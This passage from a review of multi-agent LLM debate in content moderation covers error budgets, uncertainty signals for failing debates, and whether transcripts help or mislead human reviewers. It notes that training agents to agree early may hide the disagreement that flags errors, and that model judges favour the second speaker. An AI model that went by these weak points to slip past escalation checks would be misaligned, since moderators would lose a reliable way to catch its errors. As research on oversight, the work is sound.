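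The published settings can't support a strict budget. Even if the agents were right on all 512 neighbours, the sample correction would keep the lower bound at or below 0.923. With another 5 points reserved, the system could act only if the budget were at least about 12.7%. Many moderation services would consider that far too high, and lowering it would require many more labelled cases.

When Wang and colleagues tuned a plain confidence cutoff to act on the same share of cases, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the new method's on all four data sets. They say the new method's advantage is that it turns a stated budget for wrong actions into a rule before deployment. With two labels, the top label's lead over the second is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the top label's probability, so the lead adds no information to *p* and the method again depends only on the pooled score. The budget also counts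 all wrong actions together, so an operator with rare violations would need a separate budget for missed violations.

### Signs of a failing debate

Pooled probabilities leave out how the agents reached their answers. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs during the debate. They call it "debate collapse" when a debate ends in a wrong decision, and they measure uncertainty in three ways. The first combines how often agents change their answers between rounds with how many finish with a different answer from the one they started with. The second is the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over all rounds. The third averages the spread of answers over the debate, the disagreement at the end, and the share of agents whose removal would change the result.

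Five open models, including Llama-4-Scout and Phi-4, debated for five rounds. On school mathematics, the third measure averaged 0.67 for failed debates and 0.09 for successful ones. The other two were also higher when debates failed. All three were strongly correlated, so just counting the final votes might give much of the same warning.

Like other signals based on agreement, all three measures miss an error that every agent makes from start to finish. Up to 117 of the 586 unanimous errors in Wang and colleagues' debates may have been of this kind. The other 469 began with a disagreement, so the first two measures would have recorded some uncertainty. An operator should therefore keep the first answers and not judge a case only by the final vote.

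Tang and colleagues also trained the agents to keep their answers, agree early and reach the right result. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 92.3%, and the average of the third measure fell from 0.285 to 0.058. This training could make disagreement a less reliable sign of error. Before using disagreement to decide which cases go to a person, an operator would have to check that the trained agents still disagree on the questions they get wrong.

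### What the reviewer adds

Neither of the two escalation studies used real reviewers. Both measured how often the system handed over a case and how accurate it was on the rest, but not what a person would have decided. A system that handed over every case would therefore have no recorded errors, even if reviewers would have got some of those cases wrong.

The band worth reviewing depends heavily on the reviewer's error rate. In the cost example, raising that rate from 10% to 20% narrows the band from 0.08–0.54 to 0.12–0.38, so the ibuprofen message, at 0.52, is no longer worth a review. As with a model judge, the operator has to measure the reviewer's error rate on cases near the boundary.

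Informed people sometimes disagree because their values differ. Wawer and Chudziak try to detect these cases from the pattern of the agents' disagreement. In such cases there may be no error rate to measure, and a single reviewer's answer may depend on who is on duty. The better reason to involve a person is that someone responsible for the rule should make the choice, perhaps after hearing from several reviewers.

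The reviewer could also read the debate, which might help them notice a detail that is easy to miss. In experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, debate helped human judges more than one-sided advice did, which is mildly encouraging. But the judges in both experiments lacked information that the debaters could supply, so a moderator who has the rule and the whole conversation may gain much less.

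A transcript may also sway a reviewer for bad reasons. Model judges favoured the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, and a tired moderator with hundreds of cases might do the same. This effect could be hard to notice on an ambiguous case. If ten reviewers would split six to four without the transcript and nine to one with it, they would look more reliable, but the transcript may only have pushed them towards the better-written argument.

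None of these studies gave moderators the same escalated cases with and without a transcript. An operator could run that test by assigning cases at random and varying which argument comes first. On cases with a known answer, the test would show how often reading the transcript corrects a reviewer's mistake and how often it misleads the reviewer. On ambiguous cases, it would be useful to measure how far the transcript shifts the split between reviewers, and whether the shift is towards whichever side was argued last. In daily use, reviewers could record a verdict before opening the transcript, so the operator can see how often reading it changes their minds.
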